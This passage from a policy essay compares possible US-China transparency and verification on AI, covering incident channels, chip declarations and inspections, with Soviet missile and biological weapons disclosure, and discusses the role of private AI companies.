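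The incident channel is the part of these arrangements closest to the Soviet argument. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, gives the example of an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. If the country responsible says nothing, the victim may assume that the attack was deliberate. Prompt disclosure could prevent retaliation, but it would also reveal that the country had a system capable of the attack, and perhaps how the system got in. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. He added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

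Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argue that the talks also offer valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but in Beijing it may sound like Khrushchev's reason for refusing Open Skies, which was that the Americans wanted to confirm what they only partly knew.

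### Missiles, biological weapons and AI compared

| Premise | Soviet missiles | Soviet biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals already saw most of the secret | Yes for silos, partly for mobile missiles | No, the buildings looked civilian | Yes for the largest data centres, no for unreleased models and methods |
| 2. Rivals overestimated the rest | Often, from the mid-1970s to 1986 | No, they underestimated it | Possible, but the clearest known errors are underestimates |
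| 3. The overestimates did harm | They probably affected the speed and size of American programmes | There was no overestimate to do harm | Little evidence so far; fear of a sudden lead could provoke sabotage |
| 4. Leaders believed this | Some officials did, mostly on later evidence | No sign of it | No sign of it in either government |
| 5. The belief led to inspection | Unproven | No, a defection and Western pressure led to visits | No inspections exist |

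An official could make the Soviet argument about AI today by starting with the data centres. Rivals can already see from these that a country has a large programme, so it cannot be kept completely secret. The parts they cannot see could be at least twenty times as powerful as a cautious estimate, and some strategists expect governments to attack a rival that seems about to win. A country with an ordinary programme would therefore be safer if others knew it was ordinary. It could show this without publishing its weights, by declaring its chips, letting foreigners test its models and accepting checks on large training runs. Most of the methods this might expose would be common knowledge within a year anyway.

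This argument works best for a country or company that is not far ahead and has no plans to race. Like the Soviet missiles in storage, its secrets are fewer than rivals fear, and hiding them is not very useful. Developers who say they have slowed down may be in this position. If their claim is true, they accept the disadvantages of restraint without being trusted for it.

The argument is much weaker for the leader. Its methods may really give it as much of an advantage as having several times its rivals' hardware. If so, the rivals are right to be alarmed, and disclosure would both confirm the danger and help them catch up. Disclosing missiles could only confirm the danger, since the Americans had no use for the design of an SS-20. Even a developer with nothing to hide would struggle to prove it, because a model that fails a test is not necessarily weak, and inspectors cannot count models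 a company has not mentioned.

On most of these points, AI is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme than to the missiles. The programme's large laboratories and factories were visible too, but the important facts about what happened inside had to come from people who worked there. Unlike that programme, AI development is legal, so a government that disclosed it would not be admitting to a crime, as the Soviet government would have been. This removes one strong motive for secrecy, but the commercial and military motives remain.

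The decision would also involve private companies, which had no counterpart in the Soviet case. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. If American openness reassured China, the whole United States would benefit, but the loss from any leaked method would fall on OpenAI or Anthropic. Gorbachev could overrule his generals when they objected to inspectors, but an American president would need either the companies' consent or a law requiring them to admit inspectors.
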